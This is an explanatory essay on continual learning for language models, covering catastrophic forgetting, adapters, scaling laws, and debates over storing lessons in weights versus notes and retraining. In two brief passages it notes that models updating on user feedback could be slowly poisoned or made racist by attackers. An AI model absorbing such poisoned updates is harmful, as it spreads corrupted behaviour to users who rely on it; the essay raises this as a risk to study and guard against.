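# Continual learning after deployment: whether updating a model's weights in use is a new axis of scaling, and how far models' knowledge falls short of what they could learn

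## What changes in a language model after release, and what does not

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. The developer adjusts the weights during training and, in nearly every product, leaves them fixed after release. The alternative is continual learning, which van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose make-up changes over time, so that new learning adds to the old without overwriting it.

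Researchers have worked on continual learning since the late 1980s, for most of that time with small networks. It now matters commercially because millions of people use models with fixed weights and keep correcting the same mistakes. Some researchers and investors think a model that kept learning from use would become more capable the more it was used, much as models have improved with more data and computation. Others think that good notes and a new version every few months work well enough, or that models first need a better way of learning.

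### A correction that does not last

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights in the same way on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a second model that imitates human preferences or a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

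After release, a language model's weights stay the same. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that telling a model in a chat that it did well has no effect on them.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model for a quarterly report on Monday, and the model writes it for a financial year that begins in January. She tells the model that her firm's year begins in April, and the reports are correct for the rest of the conversation. On Tuesday she asks for the next report in a new conversation, and the model again uses a financial year that begins in January.

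Monday's reports came out right because each new reply drew on the whole conversation so far, including her correction. All of it fit in the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the output changes because the input has changed, while the weights stay fixed. The correction was missing on Tuesday because a new conversation starts with an empty window. Length was not the problem, since windows can be very large. Transformer puts that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, at roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels.

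*Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving material from the context into the weights, uses the term "memory failure" for mistakes like Tuesday's, where the model performs better with the information in its context than without it. If the reports had stayed wrong on Monday even after the correction, the model might have lacked the ability to get them right, and storing the correction would not have helped.

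### Three places to keep what a model learns

The simplest fix is to put the correction back into the context. The bookkeeper can paste it into her prompt every morning, or a chat product can save it as a note in a separate database and insert it into later conversations. Transformer describes the memory feature of Anthropic's Claude this way. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) compares this reliance on notes to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos reminders on his body. The firm can also keep its handbook in a document store, from which a search step fetches relevant passages for each question. *Panini* (2026) calls this method, retrieval-augmented generation, the dominant way to add knowledge while the weights stay fixed.

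In all these cases, the change is stored as text, which lasts until someone deletes it. The text serves everyone whose conversations draw on it, which means one person for a private note and the whole staff for the handbook. Anyone with access can read and correct it. Writing a note takes almost no compute, but the search has to find it each time it is used, and the compute needed to run a model grows with the size of its window (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*). *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how summarizing a long record can silently undo a hard-won improvement by leaving out the reason for it.

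The second place a change can be stored is a module attached to the model. The most common kind is an adapter made by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The weights of one layer form a table W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with W + BA. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers to train, while the full table has about 16.8 million, or 128 times as many. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for a small change but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

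Compressed memories are another kind of module, and *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) describes two designs. MemoryLLM compresses documents into strings of numbers that each layer of the network takes in before the ordinary input. Titans, from Google, has beside the main model a small memory network whose weights change during use whenever the input is surprising.

An attached module persists as a file of numbers and affects only the requests that the operator routes through it. The April rule could be stored in an adapter that only the bookkeeper's firm uses. This requires a short training run or a stream of small updates, plus storage for every customer's module, and nobody can open an adapter and look up what it holds about financial years. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for combining memory modules with occasional changes to the main model, but they point out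 that a memory made of separate entries either grows without limit or has to be compressed, which can discard important information. A memory network that keeps updating can itself forget, which moves the problem from the main model to the module.

The remaining option is to change the weights of the main model. Once the weights encode the April rule, the software doesn't have to fetch it and it takes up no room in the context window. The developer could fine-tune the model on examples built from the correction, or use reinforcement learning to reward reports that begin in April. A third method is distillation, which trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher. The same model can be both teacher and student, with the correction in the teacher's context but not the student's, so that the student learns to answer as if it had the correction in context. *What are the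 real problems of continual learning?*, a 2026 essay, describes this "context distillation" as an effective way to move skills from the context into the weights, but expresses doubt that anyone could distil every context.

A change to the weights affects everyone who uses them. That is useful for a correction about a renamed function in a programming library, but it would be a mistake for the bookkeeper's correction, because many other firms do begin their year in January. Separate weights for each user would solve this problem, but *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes the expense and technical difficulty as a practical barrier. Rannen-Triki and colleagues explain that even a single model that learns while in use needs more computation to work out each update and, typically, more memory to keep track of it. Fixed weights also protect the model from its users. Transformer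 notes that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on all feedback.

According to Hou and colleagues, writing to the weights takes the most resources and gives the most stable recall. Writing to external stores, and then to the context, takes progressively fewer resources and is easier to inspect, but recall becomes less dependable.

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as continual learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a frozen model with a temporary context does not learn continually, because nothing persists, but accepts that an external memory can carry lessons from one trial to the next. Hou and colleagues count stored memories, libraries of reusable skills and even rule files that developers revise by hand as continual learning. The disagreement is partly about terminology. "Learning in the weights",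 or parametric learning, is a narrower term that covers only learning that changes the model's parameters.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing a model's weights can erase what it learned earlier, a risk that adding a note does not carry. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, and Roger Ratcliff a year later were the first to show how severe this loss could be. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment. They trained a small network until it correctly answered all 17 sums in the "ones" table (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9), then trained it on the 17 sums in the "twos" table. Correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to 1% after ten. By the fifteenth round, the network got none of them right.

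People forget more gradually than this. French compares the result with an older experiment in which people learned pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learned a new partner for the same nonsense syllable. Their memory of the old pairs faded slowly. Connectionists had expected something similar from their networks. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues supposed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

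The changes do not cancel because training minimises only the error on the current task. If θ is the weights and L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ are the errors on a series of tasks, a continual learner should keep the sum L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + Lₖ(θ) low. Training on the newest task alone lowers only Lₖ(θ) and does not correct for the sharp rise in L₁(θ). All the tasks share one set of weights, so a step that helps with the twos also changes the weights that produced the ones. French stresses that this sharing also lets a network generalise to new cases. Early remedies that kept the internal traces of different facts apart reduced forgetting, but some of them made generalisation worse.

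A network that loses an old task while learning a new one still has room for both. van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if the training mixes their examples. Mixing old examples into new training, called replay or rehearsal, became a standard remedy, but replaying everything requires storing all the old data and training on it again. Some of the loss is also less complete than it seems. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, found that a network that seemed to have lost its first lesson completely could often relearn it very quickly, though later work found cases where it could not.

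Catastrophic forgetting reflects a more general trade-off between stability, which is keeping what a network has already learned, and plasticity, which is its ability to learn new material. A released model with fixed weights is perfectly stable and has no plasticity. Methods that protect old weights tend to slow new learning, but plasticity can also decline without such protection. Van de Ven and colleagues cite work by Dohare and co-workers in which networks that had trained on a long run of tasks became substantially worse at learning the next. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) hypothesises that even a model with perfect stability and plasticity would generalise less well after learning from data in separate portions than after learning from all of it together. In its experiments, training on everything at once helped even when the portions were alike.

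Sources disagree about how far this applies to the largest language models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pretraining have greatly reduced the interference, while Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more.

### New versions

Chat assistants change over time, usually because the developer has replaced the model but kept the name. An assistant may give correct answers in October about events it could not have covered in March, even without web search, and a user could easily conclude that it has been learning from conversations.

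In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the report of an October 2025 seminar, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as the prevailing practice when new data arrives, and call it unsustainable. Van de Ven and colleagues explain why practitioners accept the expense: training on the new data alone shifts the network too far towards that data, and continuing to train on old and new data together often gives disappointing results. Hou and colleagues, however, report success with a cheaper method. Ibrahim and co-workers continued pretraining models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters on new text mixed with a small share of the original text, and saw almost no loss of performance on the original material. Transformer therefore overstates the case when it writes that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned.

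With either route, the developer gathers data, chooses what to include, trains the model privately, tests it, and replaces the old model for everyone at once. The bookkeeper benefits from her correction only when the next version is released, and only if the developer collected her conversation and chose to train on it. A continual learner would learn the correction soon after she made it, without retraining on all its earlier data, and would otherwise stay the same.

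In practice, the distinction is not always clear. Each round of post-training can weaken what a model learned in earlier rounds, so a developer who revises one model through several versions already has a continual-learning problem, as Hou and colleagues observe. A company that fine-tuned its latest version every night on that day's conversations would be hard to classify.

### Scaling laws and the axes in use

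A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's performance to what went into it. A common form for pretraining is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error in predicting text, N the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The two fractions shrink as the model and the data grow, steadily but with diminishing returns: if α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in N would halve the part of the error that depends on model size. The practical value of such a formula is that a developer can estimate what a very expensive run will achieve before paying for it. An input that buys capability in this predictable way is an axis of scaling.

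Pretraining was the first axis of scaling for language models, with developers adding more weights, text and computation. Reinforcement learning became another when developers found that using more computation for it kept raising scores on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. A third is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, either to reason for longer or to produce several attempts and pick one. Dorovatas and colleagues credit large-scale pretraining and test-time compute with transforming machine learning.

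Computation at the time of answering differs from learning after release, although both happen while people are using the model. Hou and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the change lasts. Extra search or sampling can improve one answer, but it usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards. On Tuesday morning the model could reason for an hour about the bookkeeper's report and still have no way of finding out that her firm's financial year begins in April. Learning after release would count as a further axis of scaling only if a given amount of additional use produced a roughly predictable gain in capability, and if that gain outlasted the conversation it came from.

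## The case for learning in the weights as a new axis of scaling

In an April 2026 essay, Aubakirova and Bornstein of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested that learning after release could become a new axis of scaling. They wrote that training models to manage their own memory, instead of leaving this to outside software, might unlock a "new dimension of scaling", and that there was an increasingly obvious gap between what models know and what they "could know". Their firm invests in AI companies, and they wanted the essay to advance the subject among start-ups, which is a reason to consult the researchers they draw on directly. The most important of these is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the laboratory Safe Superintelligence.

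In roughly the terms its holders use, the argument has four premises:

1. Lossy compression is what makes a model general. Training forces far more text into the weights than they can hold word for word, so the model has to find patterns that carry over to new cases.
2. Release stops the compression. After that, new information reaches the model only from outside, as text.
3. Stored text cannot replace compression where a skill is too tacit for words, where an adversary keeps adapting, or where the problem calls for real discovery.
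4. A model at work everywhere could pool what all its copies learn.

If all four premises hold, capability should grow with use. The premise about pooling comes mostly from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. The other three are in the investors' essay.

### Compression before and after release

Aubakirova and Bornstein imagine a filing cabinet of unlimited size that can produce any fact on request. In their view it has learned nothing, because it never had to compress the facts it holds. They take the idea from Sutskever, who describes language models as compression algorithms. The compression is lossy, like that of an MP3 file, which saves space by leaving out frequencies that people can't hear.

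Large language models have to compress their training text severely. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small language models can store by training them on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and so can be reproduced only if they are stored. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The paper mentions a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits each, those weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens, which is far too little to memorise the text. When trained on real text, the paper's models memorised until they were full, then began to replace stored specifics with reusable patterns.

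Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for compression in a different place: the internal representations that a network computes as it reads. Call the input X, its representation Z and the text to be predicted Y. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much of the input survives in the representation, and I(Y;Z) measures how much the representation reveals about what comes next. An ideal representation keeps only what helps prediction, so their score for a model is

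optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

which approaches 1 as the useless detail disappears. Over the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model, the representations first took in more information and then slowly moved towards the ideal. Across six families of models, a better score went with better results on six benchmarks.

This is decent evidence that compression accompanies general ability in large pretrained models. It is less certain that compression causes that ability. Conklin and colleagues cite earlier work on simpler networks finding that generalisation does not always require compression, and that the choice of activation function can produce the compression phase. They also found that models with fewer than 7 billion weights did not compress much late in training, which is a difficulty for plans to give each user a small model.

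It is unclear whether this carries over to learning after release. Pretraining forces a model to compress because there is far more data than the model can store. The bookkeeper's correction is only one sentence, so it doesn't force the model to compress anything. A network could store "this firm's year begins in April" without learning the more useful habit of checking a firm's financial year before writing a report. Morris and colleagues saw their models memorise data when it fit within their capacity.

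The argument might still hold if a pretrained model is already full, because new material would then have to share space with old, forcing some compression. But experiments that fill a fresh network don't settle what happens when a full one receives a little more. The capacity figure is also uncertain, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.785 bits per weight for its own networks, less than a quarter of the other estimate. The paper treats the shift to generalising as depending on how many passes through the data a network needs to memorise it, compared with how many it needs to generalise from it. If that account is correct, a brief update might end before any general solution could form, however full the network was.

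The compression argument supports training on a large body of new material more than it supports a model that adjusts itself after every remark. The LoRA adapter described earlier has 131,072 numbers and would hold about 59 kilobytes at 3.6 bits each, if a figure for whole networks applies to adapters at all. One correction would use almost none of that capacity, but a firm's archive would exceed it many times over. Training on the archive would therefore resemble pretraining, where there is also more data than the model can memorize. The start-up Engram trains adapters this way, on the documents and conversations that a team has built up.

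Experience also arrives in sequence, which can cause the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, discusses this problem in Sequoia's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The coding company Cursor avoids such forgetting by updating its autocomplete model on large batches from many users, but Javed says most uses supply only a single stream. Aubakirova and Bornstein describe further problems. Lasting rules and temporary facts are stored in the same weights, so changing one can corrupt the other. Correcting a fact does not update the conclusions that depend on it, and there is no clean way to remove a false lesson. They treat all of these as open research problems, and so concede that the benefits of compression in pretraining do not transfer automatically to learning after deployment.

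### Why a model might never be finished

Release stops the compression for any one version of a model, but developers resume it when they train the next. Those who argue for learning after deployment need a reason why that is too late, and Sutskever offered one in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said that the terms "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "pretraining" had misled the field. "AGI" caught on as a reaction to narrow systems such as chess programs. Pretraining then seemed to deliver it, because more pretraining made a model better at everything, more or less uniformly. Together the terms suggested a finished mind that could do every job on the day of its release. By that standard, Sutskever said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning for the rest. He imagined a superintelligence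 more like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

Sutton and Javed reach a similar conclusion from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Any model of the world is therefore a rough approximation, and the best an agent can do is keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. No training set, however large, would include the bookkeeper's firm and everything that will change there next year.

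Both arguments are persuasive about the need to learn after release, but much less informative about where the learning should be stored. Sutskever's apprentice could in principle rely on very good notes instead of changes to its weights. Javed accepts that some of what a model learns can stay in its context, but he maintains that the weights must be able to change too. This depends on the claim that some things cannot be put into text.

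Sutskever's contrast also raises a difficulty for the idea of a new axis. Pretraining improved models generally, while a model that learns on the job, like an apprentice, improves at the job it does. A thousand copies that each mastered one job would be very valuable, but this learning would be comparable to earlier scaling only if their gains were combined.

### What text can't carry

Patel argues that no text would let a beginner play the saxophone well on her first try, because the skill is tacit and at some point the experience has to accumulate in the brain. In his June 2025 version of the argument (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), a teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker from them alone. Patel thinks better notes would not help a third student. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual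 Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), an endless line of students write the notes themselves, and he reaches the same conclusion.

The saxophone example fits some work much better than other work. Each student starts with no skill, while a language model starts with a great deal. For many office tasks, the closer comparison is an experienced saxophonist learning a new band's arrangements, which she can learn well from notes. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are poor for the first few paragraphs but become good after he has rewritten some of its work. He is frustrated that this in-context learning is lost when the session ends, and he doubts that a summary could preserve it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that fine-tuning mixed with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's particular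 podcast tasks. This would be learning in the weights using methods that already exist.

Aubakirova and Bornstein give other examples of tacit knowledge: the texture that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless artefact in a medical scan, and the tiny fluctuations that make a voice recognisable. They write that no prompt could convey either, so such knowledge can live only in the weights. This conflates words with context, because a model that accepts images or sound can have labelled scans or a recording in its context window. The examples show that verbal description is inadequate, which is a reason to give models richer input. They are a reason to change the weights only if the model needs more examples than it can take in, or use well, at once.

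Physical skills make a stronger case for learning in the weights. Sutton points out that a person who hears the word "Paris" isn't told how to move their tongue to say it. Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's muscle movements exactly, he would make a different sound, because his mouth is different. The learner has to find the movement by trying. Javed also describes people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Some of them learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine a note, or even a folder of recordings, replacing those years of practice. However, most commercial language models are not learning physical skills, and it is an open question how much of a programmer's or an editor's skill has to be learned through practice in the same way.

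Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, make a separate argument that doesn't depend on knowledge being tacit. In Sequoia's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin says that retrieval finds only what somebody thought to search for. An employee who hears about a colleague's project may remember related work that nobody mentioned, and Lin believes that such associations can happen only in the weights. Biderman says that knowing what to search for is itself an intuition, which models sometimes lack. Putting everything into the context window would avoid the search but use much more memory. By his rough figures, the working memory that a model needs for one long Wikipedia article can reach 80 gigabytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 100. The numbers depend heavily on the model's design, and he is selling an alternative, but information does take up far more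 space in working memory than in weights. He also admits that nobody knows how to decide what a model should internalise and what it should look up.

Security, the adversarial case, gives reasons both for and against learning in the weights. Attackers change their methods, so a list of known attacks may not cover a new variant, whereas a model that had learned hundreds of attacks in its weights might recognise the variant as similar. But Aubakirova and Bornstein themselves warn that continuous updates would let an attacker poison a model slowly, with effects that persist in the weights.

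For discovery, Aubakirova and Bornstein borrow an example from Yu Sun, a researcher who works on test-time training, in which a model updates some of its weights on the problem it is solving. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after seven years of near-total isolation. He had access to the literature, but he had to invent techniques to connect two branches of mathematics, elliptic curves and modular forms. Aubakirova and Bornstein acknowledge that the story could support the opposite conclusion, that great proofs recombine existing knowledge and that language models could do the same at larger scale. They call the question empirical, so the discoveries of current models are the evidence to examine. Wiles's brain changed over the seven years, but he also wrote a lot down, so his success doesn't show which of the two a machine could do without.

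### The Era of Experience

Experience might be the largest remaining supply of training data, wherever it is best stored. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. Human data also lacks the theorems and inventions that nobody has come up with yet. They expect agents to generate new data by acting in the world and observing what happens. As agents improved, they would meet harder situations and produce better data, and the amount would eventually far exceed everything people have written.

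Such an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. It would act through software and instruments as well as dialogue, and plan by predicting the effects of its actions. Its rewards would come from the measured consequences of those actions. At present, human raters often judge an answer before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton think this limits an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. For example, a person who has eaten the cake gives better evidence about a recipe than an expert who has only read it. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and adjust how much each signal counts based on the user's satisfaction.

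Their evidence comes from systems that Silver helped build at Google DeepMind. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself, kept improving with a larger network, more games and more time per move. Silver and Sutton call its scalability "potentially unlimited".

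These are the best precedents for the idea that capability can grow with experience, but they are quite different from a chat assistant that learns on the job. A computer applied exact rules and scored every attempt instantly, so the laboratory could produce as much experience as it could pay for. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning systems never moved from closed problems like these to open-ended ones with unclear rewards. They also note that physical experience takes time, since a drug trial cannot finish overnight, and that this might naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

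The essay is neutral on whether agents should learn in their weights. A footnote allows an agent to adapt "by any means", either by updating its weights or in context. Sutton has since been blunter. In the Sequoia interview, he denies that today's assistants are continual learners, since "their weights never change". Silver has gone further in another direction, toward learning without pretraining. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, in which Huang and Lin announce their firm's investment in his new laboratory, describes a "superlearner" that would acquire all its knowledge from its own experience. That is hard to reconcile with the compression argument, which takes pretraining as its example of successful learning.

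### One model learning every job

Copies of a model that pool what they learn are not limited to the experience one learner has time for. A person works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so a million copies would collect 500 working years of experience in one hour. In his June 2025 essay, Patel imagined copies spread through the economy, each learning a different job, that could "amalgamate their learnings". One AI would in effect be learning every job in the world, and he thought it might quickly become a superintelligence in practice without any further advance in algorithms. When he put the idea to Sutskever that November, Sutskever said he thought broad deployment could produce very rapid economic growth, but that this was hard to predict because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

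By August 2026 Patel had argued that, under continual learning, the company with the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it, and extend its lead. Companies would also lose more by holding a model back. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June, a delay that would have meant four months of lost experience under continual learning. Patel admits that he is glossing over the technical problem of merging many diverging sets of weights back into one model, which may well be harder than updating one user's weights. He expects someone to solve it.

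A company can avoid the merging by sending the experience to one place and training a single model on it in batches, as Cursor does. But a company that does this every few months is retraining in the ordinary way. Notes can be pooled too, in a shared handbook. Pooling is powerful, but it gives learning in the weights a special advantage only where the other premises hold and the lesson can't be put into text.

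Pooling what copies learn also conflicts with wanting a model to learn about its own user. Javed wants to teach his version of a model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it should become. Jessy Lin makes the same point about companies, whose most useful lessons are often private or contradict one another. Engram trains a separate model for each team. If the April rule were pooled with every other firm's corrections, a model could learn that financial years vary, but the bookkeeper would still have to tell it which one her firm uses. Copies will also learn many of the same things, so each additional copy may add less than the one before.

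### A test for a new axis

An axis of scaling needs an input that developers can increase, a gain that follows predictably from the increase, and a cost that somebody can bear. Pretraining met all three conditions for years. Learning after release could be useful and still fail one of them, which would make it a valuable feature but not a new way to increase capability.

Advocates of learning from use have different inputs in mind. Patel means the amount of real work a model does and the feedback that comes with it. A developer cannot simply buy more of this, as it can with chips, because it depends on how many people use the model, what they agree to share, and how long their projects take. Biderman means the compute spent training a model on a new context. A developer can buy more compute, but the amount a model can learn from a given set of documents is limited.

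Predicting how much a model will gain from experience requires a scaling law like the one for pretraining. The improvement has to outlast the session, appear on tasks the model did not practise, and exceed whatever the model lost by forgetting. It should also be larger than the gain from keeping the same experience as notes or using it as data for the next version. A report that a model seemed better after a month in an office does not establish any of this. As Silver and Sutton describe it, AlphaZero came close to meeting these requirements within board games, where experience was easy to generate and the score was unambiguous.

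Updating a model's weights in use adds costs for both training and serving. Greenblatt pointed out that if learning from few examples takes a great deal of computation, the rapid rise that Patel imagines might be slower. Serving is expensive because chips run a model efficiently only when they process many requests on the same weights together. Patel's rough estimate in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay is that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently. A large company could fill such a batch with its own traffic, but an individual running personal weights might pay 100 times as much or more. Adapters avoid most of this extra cost, since many customers can share the main weights. Engram's founders also claim savings, because a model that has internalised a team's knowledge can sometimes answer in 100 tokens where a frontier model would use 100,000. If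 both estimates are roughly right, a big firm might recover the cost of its own weights, but the bookkeeper would do better to keep telling the model in her prompts that her year begins in April.

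## The case that context, notes and regular retraining are enough

A dozen-word note at the top of every conversation would solve the bookkeeper's problem without changing the model's weights. People who think this approach extends to most work agree with Patel that a model should keep learning after release, but they expect it to store what it learns as text, with the developer's next training run covering the rest. Aubakirova and Bornstein, who favour learning in the weights, grant that in-context learning "absolutely does work", so the dispute is about its limits.

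### A systems problem

Two months after Patel's June 2025 essay, Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *Interconnects* that continual learning as Patel presents it is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He objects to Patel's comparison of models with a human employee who improves over the months. In his analogy, the industry has stopped trying to build a bird and is turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737. He says models reason, though not as people do, and he expects their continual learning to differ from people's too. If the bookkeeper's model applies the April rule on Tuesday, she has little reason to care whether its weights or its notes changed overnight.

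Lambert blames Patel's disappointing results on how little context the models had. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models five out of ten. Lambert says most people still ask a model for one answer at a time, while complex intellectual work needs it to search through everything the user has done recently and reason about it at length. He knows of nobody who has put the whole context of their job into a form that a model can easily read. GPT-5 Pro estimated that all the writing on *Interconnects* came to about 500,000 tokens. Lambert had never tried giving a model all of it, though it would have fitted into the context windows of Claude or Gemini at the time, if not into GPT-5's window of 400,000 tokens.

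This is a fair criticism of Patel's evidence, because a hundred hours with short prompts can't show what a model would do with a full record of his work. But Lambert had no results from a full record either. He expected better tools for managing context in 2026 and, perhaps by 2027, in-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation. In August 2026 Patel still held that notes would not be enough to teach the saxophone students in his analogy.

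Lambert concedes that systems like this may never produce what some AI leaders call superintelligence, because work such as novel biological research requires skills that a model has to learn from scratch, and the internet doesn't have many examples. He argues only that many jobs need continual learning but not that much intelligence. He expects further progress to come from "more context and more horsepower", which developers are already paying for.

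### How much context a job takes

*The huge potential implications of long context inference*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how large a context window a job would fill. In its example, a model records its work as screenshots, two per second at 250 tokens each. At 500 tokens a second, one million tokens hold about half an hour of work, ten million hold almost six hours, and ten billion hold about eight months of continuous recording. Text takes much less space. Epoch AI puts a person's daily reading and thinking at roughly 100,000 tokens, or about 35 million a year.

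If text is a good enough record, a year of work would fill a one-million-token context window 35 times. Epoch AI reported that windows were growing 30-fold a year, which would close the gap in little more than a year. Products have not kept that pace. The 2026 essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* still gives one million tokens as the current length, and Epoch AI notes that Google held back a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost. For now, a model that has to remember a year of work must rely on notes much shorter than the full record.

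### Prosaic continual learning

*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how a model could learn on the job if nobody finds a reliable way to update its weights in use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already talked about the idea on Patel's podcast.

The model first does a task, keeping everything it comes across in its context window, perhaps a dozen novels' worth of text. When it finishes, it writes short memories, for example that a company prefers to communicate in German, or where to find a certain folder. Every later copy of the model has these in its window from the start. It also writes documentation, a long account of what it did and learned, which can include tools it built. The documentation stays on disk, and later copies open it when they need it.

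Writing good memories is difficult. The model has to distinguish what it learned during the task from what was already in its weights, since a fresh copy will lack only the former. It also has to predict how the fresh copy will respond to a few words without the surrounding context. The essay attributes the poor quality of early memory features, which often saved irrelevant details, to this difficulty. Models also had trouble using memories. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still tends to bring up notes from the start of its context window that are irrelevant to the question.

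The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning. After each practice task the model writes its memories and documentation, and the developer gives them to new copies that work on further tasks. The version of the essay on its author's own site gives the reward as a formula, which in more compact notation is

Reward = f(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) − g(ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ, W)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the scores of the successive copies, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the lengths of their memories, and W is the window size. The first term rewards notes that help later copies do well. The second penalises length, because performance could otherwise drop abruptly once the notes outgrew the window.

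As a rough guess, the essay suggests making 89% of the follow-up tasks similar to the first (as two jobs for the same employer are), 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Over a long sequence of copies, the model would also learn to correct and delete what earlier copies wrote.

Developers could add this to their current post-training without major changes. It would still change the weights, but only before release, to teach the model the general skill of taking and using notes. Nobody has shown that the scheme works as described, and the essay calls it a sketch.

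### When the notes fill the window

Memories take up space that the model also needs for its work. If W is the window, T the space that a task needs, n the number of tasks a day and m the new memory from each task, the spare space lasts for

days = (W − T) / (n × m)

In the essay's hypothetical example, a future Claude 5 has a context window of one million tokens and does ten tasks a day, each of which needs 500,000 tokens and adds 1,000 tokens of memory. At 10,000 tokens a day, the memories would fill the remaining 500,000 tokens in 50 days. The numbers are invented, and changing any of them would change the result.

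| Change to the example | Spare space (tokens) | New memory per day (tokens) | Days until full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Window of 2 million tokens | 1,500,000 | 10,000 | 150 |
| Tasks that need 900,000 tokens | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 40 tasks a day | 500,000 | 40,000 | 12.5 |
| 100 tokens of memory per task | 500,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

Doubling the window triples the time, because all of the extra million tokens go to notes. Longer tasks shorten the time, and developers want models to take on longer tasks. Reducing the memory per task is the most promising change. According to the essay, 1,000 tokens is very high, since 10,000 tokens a day is like a person permanently memorising 6,000 words every day. Most memories could be pointers to the relevant documentation. The right amount also depends on the job. A programming assistant might need very little, while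 a model steering a robot through a factory might need a map and a description of every mistake from earlier trips.

In the example, Claude 5.1 arrives after 50 days, more capable because its developer has trained it further in the usual way. It starts by improving and shortening the notes it inherits. The essay suggests that this, together with a longer context window, might give it another 50 days, after which the cycle could repeat.

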